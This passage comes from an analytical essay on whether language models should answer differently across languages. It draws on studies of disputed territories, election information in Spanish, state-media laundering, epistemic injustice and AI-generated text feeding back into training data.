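Who owns a disputed territory is hard to state, even though it looks like a question of fact. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces a dataset of 251 disputed territories, with multiple-choice questions in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them. One model assigned Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic.

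Of the 251 territories, 161 are controlled by a single country. GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when answering in the country's own language, but 63.2% of the time in its rivals' languages. Making the model begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper" cut the gap from about 14 percentage points to 7. Making it begin as a citizen of the country whose language it was using widened the gap to 20.

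Li and colleagues accept that users may want answers adapted to their cultural norms, but argue that this is less desirable for questions about territory. Answers about what colour brides wear can differ between countries without contradiction, but saying in Russian that Crimea belongs to Russia contradicts saying in Ukrainian that it belongs to Ukraine.

Russian and Ukrainian texts do disagree about Crimea, which supports the reflection claim, but the multiple-choice format combines several questions that have the same answer in any language. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, both countries claim it, and most of the world considers it part of Ukraine. GPT-4 came fairly close to saying this. It answered "Russia" in Russian, noting the international recognition of Ukraine's claim, and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, noting that the annexation was illegal. The charge of bias is therefore mostly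 about which fact the model presented as the answer.

Once the model has stated those facts, the remaining question is who ought to own Crimea. Neither the test of language-independence nor consistency across languages settles that. GPT-4 took the same side in Hebrew and Arabic when it assigned the Golan Heights to Israel, though it mentioned that other countries recognise the area as Syrian.

### "Is China an autocracy?"

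People also disagree about what a word in this question means. After Waight and colleagues retrained a model on government-scripted news, its answer rejected the label, citing China's "people's democracy".

Some of the facts behind the question of whether China is an autocracy are the same in any language. For example, no party in China may compete with the Communist Party for national power. If an autocracy is a state whose voters cannot remove its rulers, China is one. The Party calls China a "people's democracy", and its definition of democracy doesn't require competing parties.

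The scripted answer accurately reports how the Chinese government describes its political system, in English as much as in Chinese. But as an answer to whether China is an autocracy, it could be called biased, because it adopts the government's definition without saying so. A flat "yes" also depends on an unstated definition, though it fits the facts better. A model could give the same answer in every language if it gave the facts, stated a definition and noted that the government rejects the label. Someone who thinks the definition is too Western could at least see where to disagree.

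### A son's education or a daughter's

The reflection claim fits this question poorly because the models' answers show little of the disagreement among people. Many people around the world would put a son's education before a daughter's, but the chatbots that Piper tested rejected the idea in all six languages. That uniform answer is inaccurate if models should match the opinions of each language's speakers, but correct if equal treatment is simply right, in which case a model that accepted the idea in some languages would be biased.

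The test of language-independence can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether f is the same everywhere, or exists at all.

### Feedback on a business plan

In Anthropic's example, Claude might judge the same business plan warmly in Hindi and rigorously in Russian. Reviewing the plan combines both kinds of task. Checking whether it underestimates the rent is language-independent, while deciding how to tell the owner is language-dependent, like writing a cover letter.

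A decent defence of the difference here is that Claude has learned from its training data how people politely criticise each other's work in each language. The difference is harmless if the Hindi speaker understands the polite phrasing and ends up equally worried about the rent, but it is a fault if the warmth hides the problem. If the Hindi reply leaves out the rent altogether, no reader can infer the warning from the tone.

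Anthropic has not measured how these differences affect users. Researchers could do so by asking people to read the feedback in each language and estimate the plan's chance of success. If their estimates agreed, the feedback would differ only in how polite it is.

### A vaccine schedule

The right ages for a child's vaccinations differ between countries, so a German answer and a Portuguese answer may differ and both be right. The correct answer depends on where the child lives, not on the language of the question. A child in Mexico City needs the same vaccines at the same ages whether the parent asks in Spanish or in English.

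If a model learns the German schedule from German websites and repeats it in German, it gives most users a useful answer by reflecting its training data. But a German-speaking parent in Switzerland gets the wrong schedule, and so does a Turkish-speaking parent in Berlin who is given Turkey's. Both could fairly complain of bias if the model regularly gives worse answers to people who live outside the main country where their language is spoken.

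In an example from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025), a model asked for the emergency number shouldn't answer 911 in every language. But language is a poor guide to location. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, and the emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico.

Their own experiment has this weakness. They took BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, and removed phrases such as "in Greece", so that the model had to infer the country from the prompt language. That is reasonable for Greek, but for Spanish they chose Spain, so a model that answered correctly for Mexico would lose points.

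Language is no better as a guide to nationality, even when the model has been told the nationality. In the main example from Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, a British user asks a question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They gave three open models 391 multiple-choice items, based on 79 everyday questions, in eight languages. They measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa,

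κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is how often two languages get the same answer and Pₑ is how often they would by chance. If chance agreement is 25% and actual agreement is 50%, κ is 0.33. Their version counts every invalid answer as a disagreement, so a model can't raise its score by producing nonsense.

| Model | κ with no stated nationality | κ when told to answer as a person from a given country (average) |
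|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.324 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.424 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.618 |

Stating a nationality barely helped. Even a high κ would not prove that a model had followed the instruction, because a model that gave a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages would be perfectly consistent.

Factual questions about a culture should also get the same answer in every language. What Mongolians eat at New Year is the same whether someone asks in Mongolian or English. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of knowledge about Asian cultures, found that Claude's answers about Mongolian culture agreed between those two languages only 65.2% of the time, and all the open models were below 50%. Answers about Korean culture were more consistent, perhaps because Korean films, music and television have spread widely.

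### One answer, local answers or several views

People who agree about facts can still disagree about how a model should answer questions about values. Three positions are common: the model should give the same verdict everywhere, adapt its verdict to local norms, or present several views in every language.

Piper thinks some value questions have right answers. She writes that she is "not a cultural relativist" and that a model "is getting the right answer" when it says a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son. She doesn't want to train a sexist AI to please people with sexist views, though she thinks they should be free to train their own. She also likes the idea of everybody talking to chatbots in "a single shared reality" instead of separate bubbles.

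The first argument applies only to questions that have a right answer, and people disagree about which ones do. Someone who is certain of the answer about daughters may be much less certain whether a grown son should move out of his parents' house. The argument from shared reality applies to more questions, but it would support any shared answer, including one that Piper disliked. Another drawback is that a mistake in a shared answer reaches everyone.

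The case for adapting answers is that advice has to work where the user lives. A woman who follows a chatbot's suggestion to confront her father-in-law has to deal with how her family reacts. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on adapting ChatGPT to different countries, lists "reflecting cultural norms and values" as part of what makes AI locally relevant.

But many people don't share the norms of the place where they live, and their language reveals even less about their beliefs. Suppose a girl asks, in a language whose speakers mostly favour sons, whether her parents are right to pay for her brother's degree but not hers. A model that adapts its verdict to those speakers would side with her parents, though she may well have asked because she disagrees with everyone around her. The model could instead adapt only the practical advice. It could tell her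 that she deserves the degree as much as her brother does, and suggest that she first win over a sympathetic aunt.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, mostly favours presenting several views. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If a user asks about a jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the model should explain why some people value it and others criticise it, without recommending modern courts instead. But the model should clearly say that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that neutrality may be controversial on topics that some people consider morally wrong.

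The exception is hard to apply to less extreme cases. OpenAI's examples don't include the education of daughters, but a United Nations convention that nearly every country has joined requires equal access to education for women, so the topic could fall under the exception. If it doesn't, the girl gets a balanced survey of reasons for paying only for her brother's education.

OpenAI also wants a model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The result depends on whose acceptance counts. If a model counts only speakers of the prompt language, the local majority's view gets most of the space, and presenting several views turns into adapting to local norms. A survey of opinions is also sometimes the wrong kind of answer, as it was for the woman in Piper's test whose husband had hit her and who needed to know where to get help.

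### Criticism for sameness and for difference

A developer can expect criticism whether its model gives the same answers in every language or different ones. Critics say that uniform answers impose the outlook of English-language text on everyone, and they call differing answers language bias. Luo and colleagues made both complaints in the same study, the first about ChatGPT and the second about Google.

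The anthropologist Gareth Barkin, writing in Asia Times, argues against giving the same answer in every language. A friend asked ChatGPT in Indonesian how to handle a family dispute. The reply, in flawless Indonesian, advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin considers this American advice, at odds with the importance Indonesian families tend to place on consensus and harmony.

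He then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages on several Indonesian concepts. One was *malu*, which dictionaries often translate as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as more social, an awareness of one's place among other people. A person might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. All three models mentioned this social side when asked to define the word. But when Barkin used it in a scenario without asking for a definition, they treated it as an individual's private feeling. A typical reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

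Barkin's article gives no counts, and anthropologists' descriptions may not match how a teenager in Jakarta uses the word today. Still, the models could define *malu* and then failed to apply the definition. The word also means the same thing in an English question as in an Indonesian one. If Barkin is right, this mistake is partly factual and can be criticised without appealing to local values.

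The family dispute is different because the advice is not false, but based on a particular idea of family. Models from other developers can give advice based on different ideas. Barkin reports that for a disagreement at work, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing, while Western models recommend speaking directly in private.

The two complaints conflict less than they seem to. Steinert and Kazenwadel, like Li and colleagues, object when the prompt language changes the facts a model gives, while Barkin objects when a model assumes the same social setting for everybody. A developer could address both by keeping the facts the same in every language and basing the social setting on what users reveal about themselves.

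The dilemma remains when users don't mention their circumstances or values. A model can easily ask which country a child lives in before giving a vaccine schedule, but asking how much someone values family harmony before advising him about his brother is more awkward. If the model doesn't ask, it has to assume something, and critics can object whether it guesses from the user's language or assumes the same thing about everyone.

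### What training for consistency costs

Researchers have faced the same dilemma when trying to make models more consistent. Han and colleagues tested four methods for making a model handle different languages more similarly, using a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and six languages other than English. They measured shared knowledge with academic questions and local knowledge with the BLEnD questions whose place names had been removed.

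All four methods improved the academic scores on average but lowered the local ones. The largest academic gain was 2.3 points. Another method raised the academic score by 1.9 points but lowered the local score by 3.4, the largest loss of the four. Han and colleagues call such losses "cultural erasure". Some of the points are lost because models stop guessing the country from the language, which is not always bad, as the Spanish example shows.

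The trade-off may depend partly on technique. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Han and colleagues found that they could best improve shared knowledge in the middle layers and local knowledge in deeper ones. Adjusting the two sets of layers separately improved scores on both kinds of knowledge for all the methods, though some local knowledge was still lost.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found a less regular pattern on BLEnD, where greater similarity between languages only occasionally came with lower accuracy, mainly in languages other than English. The gains in consistency tended not to extend to subjects that the training questions didn't cover.

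Resck and colleagues ask a model the same question in eight languages, take the most common answer, and train the model to prefer it in all eight, so English is not the standard. This raised κ by between 0.07 and 0.10 while largely preserving the models' knowledge of particular cultures. The method makes sense when the user's nationality is known and the language should not matter. When nothing is known about the user, it still replaces less common answers with the most common one, and a critic like Barkin might ask why the Indonesian answer should be replaced when the question has no correct answer.

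### What developers promise

OpenAI has published a rule on localisation, its term for adapting a model to a country. In ChatGPT, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, OpenAI must tell the user in the reply what type of information is missing and why. The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula and teaching methods.

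The rule would forbid giving a lower death toll in Hebrew than in other languages, but would allow a gentler tone in Hindi. It's less clear how it applies to family advice, where reflecting local values could change the advice itself without changing any fact. The rule covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require it.

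A rule about deliberate changes also doesn't prevent accidental ones that come from training data. OpenAI said in the 2025 *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully follow the document. It has since reorganised the document around five core values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

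Anthropic has no comparable rule. It says its constitution for Claude doesn't specify how the model's values should vary between languages, and that it would need to understand and weigh the views of people who speak those languages before deciding.

### Putting both answers side by side

Most users never see how a chatbot answers in other languages. The University of Zurich, where Steinert works, warned in its account of the airstrike study that most users would find such biases hard to detect. This suggests that a difference is acceptable if users would still accept it after seeing both answers side by side in their own language.

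"Accept" has to mean more than being happy with one's own answer. A Hebrew speaker and an Arabic speaker might each believe the death toll they got and dismiss the other as propaganda. The better question is whether each reader thinks it right for the other person to get the other answer. Nobody in these studies asked users that, so the results below are guesses:

| Question | Would readers accept the difference? |
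|---|---|
| Death toll of an airstrike | No, because the strike had only one death toll |
| Who owns Crimea | Not if the answers name different owners, but perhaps if they give the same facts in a different order |
| Whether China is an autocracy | Probably not, though readers would disagree about which answer to change |
| A son's education or a daughter's | Some would, including people who favour sons |
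| Feedback on a business plan | Yes if only the tone differs, no if one reply leaves out a serious flaw |
| Vaccine schedule | Yes if the children live in different countries |

The criterion gives sensible results for the airstrike, the business plan and the vaccines. It also works without a definition of f, because readers can object to a difference without agreeing on the correct answer. Bilingual people could test it easily, since they can read both answers without a translation.

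Users' acceptance of a difference between languages can't be enough to justify it. Suppose a model gives different answers in different languages about whether a daughter should go to university. A father who favours sons may be content for families abroad to hear a different answer, and a tolerant reader abroad may think that other countries should follow their own customs. Both would accept the difference, but the girl who loses her place at university may never be asked. Users' objections can also be unreasonable, as when a nationalist rejects any answer that mentions a neighbouring country's claim to a territory.

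The criterion also can't detect a mistake that a model makes in every language. A user who compared the English and Indonesian advice about *malu* might find no difference to object to, and would need to know the word to see what both answers left out.

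## The argument that an accurate reflection can do harm

Some critics accept that a model has copied its training data faithfully, but object that the copy hurts people. They can leave the meaning of "bias" open. Their argument runs:

1. Power, exclusion or past injustice has distorted some of the text in the training data.
2. A faithful model passes the distortion on.
3. It does so with added effect, because it reaches many people, sounds authoritative or hides where the text came from.
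4. Passing the distortion on in this way damages or wrongs someone.
5. So accuracy to the data is no defence.

The third premise explains why a chatbot might do more harm than the newspapers it learned from. The fourth covers two complaints, that people are damaged and that they are wronged. People are damaged if they end up worse off, for example because they miss a voter registration deadline. They can also be wronged without any loss, as when a court discounts a witness because of her accent but still reaches the right verdict. Critics need evidence about what happened to people to show damage, and an argument about what people were owed to show a wrong.

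An accurate report that a restaurant failed its hygiene inspection harms the owner, but the reporter has done nothing wrong. To reach their conclusion, critics therefore also have to assume that the developer could have reduced the harm with reasonable effort and without causing something worse. Several of the replies dispute this assumption.

### How a true sentence can mislead

The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2011), in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, defends objecting to some accurate statements. One of her examples is "women are more submissive than men". She writes that where men dominate, this is a true generalisation and people are justified in believing it, but she would still deny it.

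Her explanation concerns generics, which are generalisations without a word such as "all" or "most". When someone says that tigers have stripes, listeners normally infer that tigers have them because of what it is to be a tiger. If nobody objects, the speakers then take this inference for granted. "Women have noses" sounds strange because it suggests that noses have something to do with being a woman. "Dobermans have pointy ears" misleads people who don't know that owners have the puppies' ears cropped. Haslanger thinks submissiveness is caused by social relations, so the sentence about it is true but what it suggests is false.

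A listener can block the suggestion by denying the sentence or by stating the real cause. Haslanger, a vegetarian, denies that cows are food, but she would accept "cows are food, given existing social practices".

Her chapter predates chatbots but applies easily to them. Suppose a user asks who cares for old people in their country, and the model answers, "Daughters look after their parents." This may be true, and it may match what people write in the user's language. But it also implies that daughters are naturally suited to the work. "Daughters do most of this work, largely because families expect it of them" gives the same fact without that implication. Comparing the model's answers with the training text would not reveal the problem, because the text may contain the same misleading sentence thousands of times.

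In *The normal, the natural and the good* (2014), Haslanger argues that default assumptions of this kind help explain how beliefs about people's natures spread and survive. She relies mostly on how particular sentences sound to competent speakers, so her argument shows that accurate output can mislead, but not how often chatbots mislead anyone. A chatbot also usually writes several paragraphs, so it has room to state the missing cause.

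### State rhetoric without its source

Waight and colleagues argue that models launder state rhetoric. Repeating it in a chatbot's own voice "severs information and opinion from their source", and they fear this will make state media more persuasive.

The same words could persuade a reader more when she can't see their original source. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives a new policy a 50% chance of working. She thinks a state newspaper would praise the policy 95% of the time if it worked and 90% if it didn't. Praise from that newspaper multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises her estimate to 51%. She expects a chatbot to praise 80% of policies that work and 20% of those that don't, so the same praise from the chatbot multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and raises her estimate to 80%.

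The effect depends entirely on her trusting the chatbot more than the newspaper. If she trusted both equally, she would reach 80% either way, and if she distrusted both, she would hardly move. Waight and colleagues did not test this on readers. They cite many studies in which text from language models persuaded people, but those studies don't show that removing the source adds to the effect. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues in which AI-written propaganda could be as persuasive as articles by professional propagandists. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that the AI-written propaganda was more persuasive.

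The source also often disappears before the text reaches a model, since most of the copies Waight and colleagues found were not on known government or news sites.

One objection is that people already read biased news in their own language. This applies well to someone who has read scripted newspapers for thirty years and may learn little from a chatbot that gives the same account. It applies less well to a Chinese speaker who grew up in Malaysia, or to a teacher marking an essay that a student wrote with a chatbot's help, since neither has chosen to read a state newspaper.

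Waight and colleagues also worry about incentives, because a government that can change chatbots' answers by publishing more text has a reason to publish more. They think the influence so far has been unintentional, but others believe some governments are already trying to influence the answers. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, who writes that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. She is describing propaganda aimed at foreigners, which differs from a domestic newspaper printing the ministry's script.

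A developer could eliminate the difference between languages without solving this problem, for example by having the system secretly translate every question. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove only a visible symptom. The state's text would still be in the training data, and users in every language would get the same mixture.

### One side's account of a war

A second proposed harm is that chatbots limit people to the view of a conflict presented in one language. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) tested this for systems that first find documents that seem relevant to a question and then use a language model to write an answer from them.

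Sharma and colleagues tested the models on an invented war between a Main Family and a Branch Family, and on a festival on an invented planet. A real war would have been a poor test because the models would already have learned about it. One set of documents about the war took the Main Family's side, and another took the Branch Family's. The two sets about the festival agreed on some facts and contradicted each other on others. The researchers had the documents translated so that every set existed in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, making 170 documents in all.

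The first test covered the search stage, in which programs rank documents by how closely each document's embedding matches the question's. Across eight programs, 68% of the ten highest-ranked documents were in the prompt language. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 20%.

For the second stage, they skipped the search and gave language models documents from both sets, in different combinations of languages. This is where the answers came from:

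| Source of the answer | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The document in the prompt language | 42 |
| The document in another language | 30 |
| Both | 9 |
| Neither | 20 |

The preference almost disappeared when a question asked for a fact that only one document contained (41% compared with 40%). A user can therefore get the other side's facts by asking for them, but only if the user knows they exist. When no document was in the prompt language, the models relied most on English documents (49%) and least on Arabic ones (40%). The gap is modest, and the order of the five languages matters more here than its size.

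These answers did not accurately reflect what the models had read. A model that receives two accounts of a war and reports only one has misrepresented its documents, even if every sentence in its answer matches a source. If the answers did harm, the harm came partly from this inaccuracy, so calling them an accurate reflection couldn't excuse it.

The language models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Aya, all now old. But the behaviour persists in the newer models that Östling and Kurfalı tested. These also tended to give only one side when documents conflicted, and many favoured documents in the prompt language when the collections were long.

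The experiment can't show that users end up with a narrower view than they would otherwise have. Sharma and colleagues compare the systems with an ideal in which everyone hears both sides. Someone who reads only Hindi newspapers sees no Chinese documents, so a search in which a third of the results are foreign could widen her view considerably. She may also want sources in Hindi because she can check them. But she may assume that a chatbot has read everything, while she knows that her newspaper is Indian. Sharma and colleagues didn't test users, but they cite experiments in which biased AI influenced people, including one in which writing with an opinionated model affected users' own views.

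### Voting rules in English and Spanish

The best evidence of worse service comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The researchers tested six chatbots on American election rules in June 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about matters such as registration and voting by mail, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. They asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search switched on.

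Human coders compared the replies to the ordinary questions with answers that the researchers had compiled from official sources. Of the English replies, 71% were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish replies. (One passage of the report gives the gap as 14 points, but its main figures give 16.) About 10 of those 16 points came from replies that were accurate but incomplete, omitting, for example, a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot for voters without the required identification. The other 6 came from replies with outdated or false information, which made up 12% of the English replies and 18% of the Spanish ones.

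Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall gap. Suppose that the six chatbots all tend to fail on the same questions, so that their 900 replies in each language are worth only 150 independent ones. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.71 × 0.29/150 + 0.55 × 0.45/150) = 0.055,

or 5.5 points, and the gap is almost three times as large. For a single chatbot the evidence is thinner. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, which could be luck, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%, which almost certainly isn't.

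The chatbots had one of their worst results on the simplest question, whether a voter could vote by mail in a given state. They answered it completely 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points less often than in English. The Spanish replies were no shorter, but literal translation sometimes confused things that are distinct in election law, such as polling places and county election offices.

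A Spanish speaker can get a worse answer even if nobody has distorted any text, though training data may play some part. The election rules are the same in both languages, and the chatbots cited much the same mix of sources. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to chatbots leaving out information rather than lacking it. Chatbots sometimes answer without looking anything up, which plausibly contributes to the gap. Only a third of the replies without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

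The gap nearly disappeared on the leading questions, where the chatbots refuted the false claims in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. The researchers think that models do well on famous falsehoods because journalists have already refuted them at length. The Spanish replies were worst on the procedural details that decide whether a ballot counts.

The study has weak points. The ten states included places with recently changed rules, where any chatbot would struggle, and the researchers tested five of the six models through programming interfaces rather than the apps that voters use. They also measured the quality of answers, not what voters did with them. The problem may since have been fixed in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had begun by 20 October to draw on voting information from the organisation Democracy Works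 "across languages".

### Missing concepts and discounted witnesses

Some critics call these problems epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. She distinguishes two kinds. Testimonial injustice is giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or get others to understand it, because shared concepts were developed without them.

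Kay and colleagues illustrate the first kind with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and stank, and officials dismissed them until researchers found alarming levels of lead. A chatbot that faithfully reflected the local record before those findings could also have done harm. If official reassurances outnumbered residents' complaints in that record, the chatbot would have told a worried mother that the water was safe.

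According to Kay and colleagues, this kind of injustice occurs between people when a listener gives a speaker too little credit. With a chatbot, it also requires users to give the machine too much credit, trusting it over the people who were there. The chatbot's huge audience and apparent objectivity then spread the prejudice further. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the same data can silence people simply by containing few of their words.

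Kay and colleagues' evidence for this amplification is weak. It comes from NewsGuard, which asked ChatGPT in January 2023 to write up 100 false narratives. ChatGPT complied 80% of the time, and in March 2023 GPT-4 complied every time. But NewsGuard requested falsehoods, so its results don't show that the models give prejudiced answers to people who want the truth. Kay and colleagues themselves call the test a simulation. The chatbots in the 2026 election study refuted most false claims, though that study used leading questions instead of requests for propaganda.

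Kay and colleagues also describe an injustice of access, in which people get worse information because of who they are or what language they speak. Their example, the airstrike figures from GPT-3.5, illustrates unequal information well but is a poor example of harm from accurate reflection, because the model's death tolls did not match the Arabic news reports about those strikes.

The complaint about concepts applies most directly to languages with little text. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) builds on work by Helm and colleagues, who argue that language technology is precise for the languages of dominant groups but poor at expressing ideas that matter in other communities. The paper adds that a language can thrive in daily life but barely appear online, and treats this gap as a direct source of hermeneutical injustice.

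Everyday Hungarian, for example, uses different words for an older brother and a younger one. A translation system built around English lacks this distinction, and if it picks the more common word, "my brother is three years younger than me" can become "my older brother is three years younger than me". More Hungarian text would not necessarily help if the system still passed every sentence through English.

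It is less clear that such a mistake is an injustice in Fricker's sense. Hungarians still have a word for a younger brother and can use it with each other. The failure is in the system, and it becomes serious when people have to go through the system to reach someone with power over them, such as an asylum officer who reads a machine translation of their statement. If the translation makes an applicant's older brother appear younger than she is, she might seem to be lying, and the gap in concepts would then also have damaged her credibility. This harm is plausible, but finding out how often it happens requires research on courts and offices as well as models.

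### When outputs become training data

Chatbots' answers end up on web pages, which developers collect to train new models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share is rising faster each year. The estimate corrects for errors in the detector, which also flagged a good deal of text on pages from before chatbots existed. It includes pages where AI only edited the text, and developers filter the pages they collect, so it does not measure how much of the training data is AI-generated.

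A model may pass its distortions to later models trained on its text. Whether a distortion grows this way depends on whether the models accurately reproduce the proportions in their training data. Suppose 60% of what people write about a policy is favourable, and this never changes. If every model reproduces the proportion in its training data, AI-written text will also be 60% favourable, and the overall proportion will stay at 60% however much AI-written text there is.

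Now suppose that each model exaggerates the majority as it would at a temperature of 0.5, which turns 60% into 69%. If a is the share of AI text in the training data and f(p) is the model's output after training on data with a favourable share p, the next model's data will contain

p′ = (1 − a) × 0.6 + a × f(p).

Repeating this until the figure settles gives:

| AI share of the training data | Favourable text if models copy faithfully | Favourable text if models exaggerate |
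|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 75% | 60% | 89% |

In this example, AI text does little damage when it makes up a quarter of the training data, because the human text keeps bringing the favourable share back towards the level in human writing. When AI text makes up three-quarters, the minority view nearly disappears. Models that reflect their training data accurately could still do subtler harm by slowing change. Suppose people turned against the policy and only 40% of their new writing were favourable. If a quarter of the next training set came from an older model whose text was 60% favourable, the whole set would still be 45% favourable.

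Languages with little human text are presumably more exposed, because it takes fewer machine-made pages to outnumber the human ones. But machine-made text can also help such languages. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a dataset of 1.7 trillion tokens, made by translating a high-quality English collection into nine languages. A model trained on it matched or outperformed leading models on reasoning tasks in those languages, despite being trained on much less data. A Welsh speaker may reasonably prefer a capable chatbot with an English outlook to one that hardly works. But the reasoning tests do not measure whether the model still reflects what Welsh speakers write about, and text translated from English is unlikely to include much of that.

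### What correcting the text would cost

Removing scripted news from the training data can misinform people just as repeating it can. If a developer removed all it could find, the model would have less information about what people in China read every day. It might describe Chinese politics without the phrases that officials use, and it would be worse at identifying paragraphs that sound like a government script. Goldberg makes the same argument about slurs, which a model must be trained on to detect.

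Removal is also difficult. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily undo the effect of particular training data without damaging a model. Filters also make systematic mistakes. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters that developers use to clean pretraining data and three guardrails that block unwanted output. On sentences from Common Crawl, these systems flagged too many mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. Filters can therefore remove such sentences before training, and guardrails can block them when the model answers. A developer trying to protect these groups could make them less visible.

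Naming the source avoids much of this. A model can report that state newspapers call China a people's democracy, and that the government scripts much of what they print. Users then know where the claim comes from and can decide how far to trust it. The attribution qualifies state rhetoric as "given existing social practices" qualifies Haslanger's sentence about cows. This works best when the model has looked something up and can link to it. When an opinion comes from thousands of unsigned web pages in its training data, the model may have no source to name.

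Another objection is that correction gives developers too much power. If a company may adjust its model whenever the training text seems distorted, it decides what counts as distortion for millions of people. Recent cases give reason to worry. In 2025 xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered its chatbot Grok towards a political topic, which news reports identified as South Africa's racial politics. In 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, which the company attributed to overcompensating for diversity. The answers of DeepSeek's R1 closely followed the Chinese government's political preferences. Sharma and colleagues, who want developers to show users more perspectives, also warn that concentrated control over AI would let a few people manipulate what everyone reads.

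This objection is serious, but leaving the text alone leaves more of the power with whoever publishes the most, which for Chinese politics is the government. The objection also applies much more to corrections that require a lot of political judgement, such as deciding how favourably a model should describe the Communist Party. Making Spanish answers about absentee ballots as complete as English ones requires almost none, because the election office has published the rules. Developers could reduce the risk by saying what they changed and why, so that outsiders could check.

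### From a measured difference to an effect on people

A difference between two sets of answers is not yet an effect on anyone. Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot about voting in Spanish, and that 16% of them get an incomplete or wrong answer that they would not have got in English. Some will check with the election office, and for others the missing detail won't matter. If 20% rely on the answer alone and the gap matters to 5% of those, the number who run into trouble is

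100,000 × 0.16 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 160.

If the rates are 2% and 1% instead, the estimate is 3. If they are 50% and 20%, it is 1,600. Only the 16-point gap comes from the study. The other figures are guesses, so the measured gap is compatible with anything from minor to serious harm.

The proposed harms differ in how much of the path from text to person researchers have covered:

| Proposed harm | What researchers have measured | What remains an argument |
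|---|---|---|
| State rhetoric loses its source | More favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom | Readers believe it more than they would in a newspaper |
| One side of a conflict | A preference for documents in the prompt language, in invented conflicts | Users end up with a narrower view than they had before |
| Worse service | Less complete and less accurate election answers in Spanish | Voters miss deadlines or lose ballots |
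| Missing concepts and discounted witnesses | Filters that flag some groups too often, and individual misreadings | People lose credibility or can't make themselves understood |
| Feedback into training data | AI text on about a quarter of crawlable pages | Later models express a narrower range of views |

Worse service comes closest to a demonstrated harm, because a person who asks for the rules and gets only half of them is already worse off. It also depends least on the idea that the model faithfully reflects its training data. Laundering fits that idea much better, but the evidence for its added effect on readers is weaker.

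A critic who argues that unequal answers are unfair, even when they do no damage, needs less evidence about their effects. Suppose a Spanish speaker gets an incomplete list of voting deadlines from a chatbot, phones the county office and votes on time. She has lost perhaps half an hour, but she can still ask why a company that offers its chatbot in English and Spanish gave her the worse list. Pointing to the training data would be a weak answer.

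## What representative would mean for a system used worldwide

People who want a model to do better than copy its training text often suggest that its answers should be representative. The word means different things when applied to an opinion poll, a typical small town and a member of parliament. Calling a model representative therefore tells users little until someone says which population it represents and in what way.

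### What the word has meant

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, follow the word through more than a century of statistics and politics. They draw on the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, who traced its many meanings, and on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Four meanings bear on language models:

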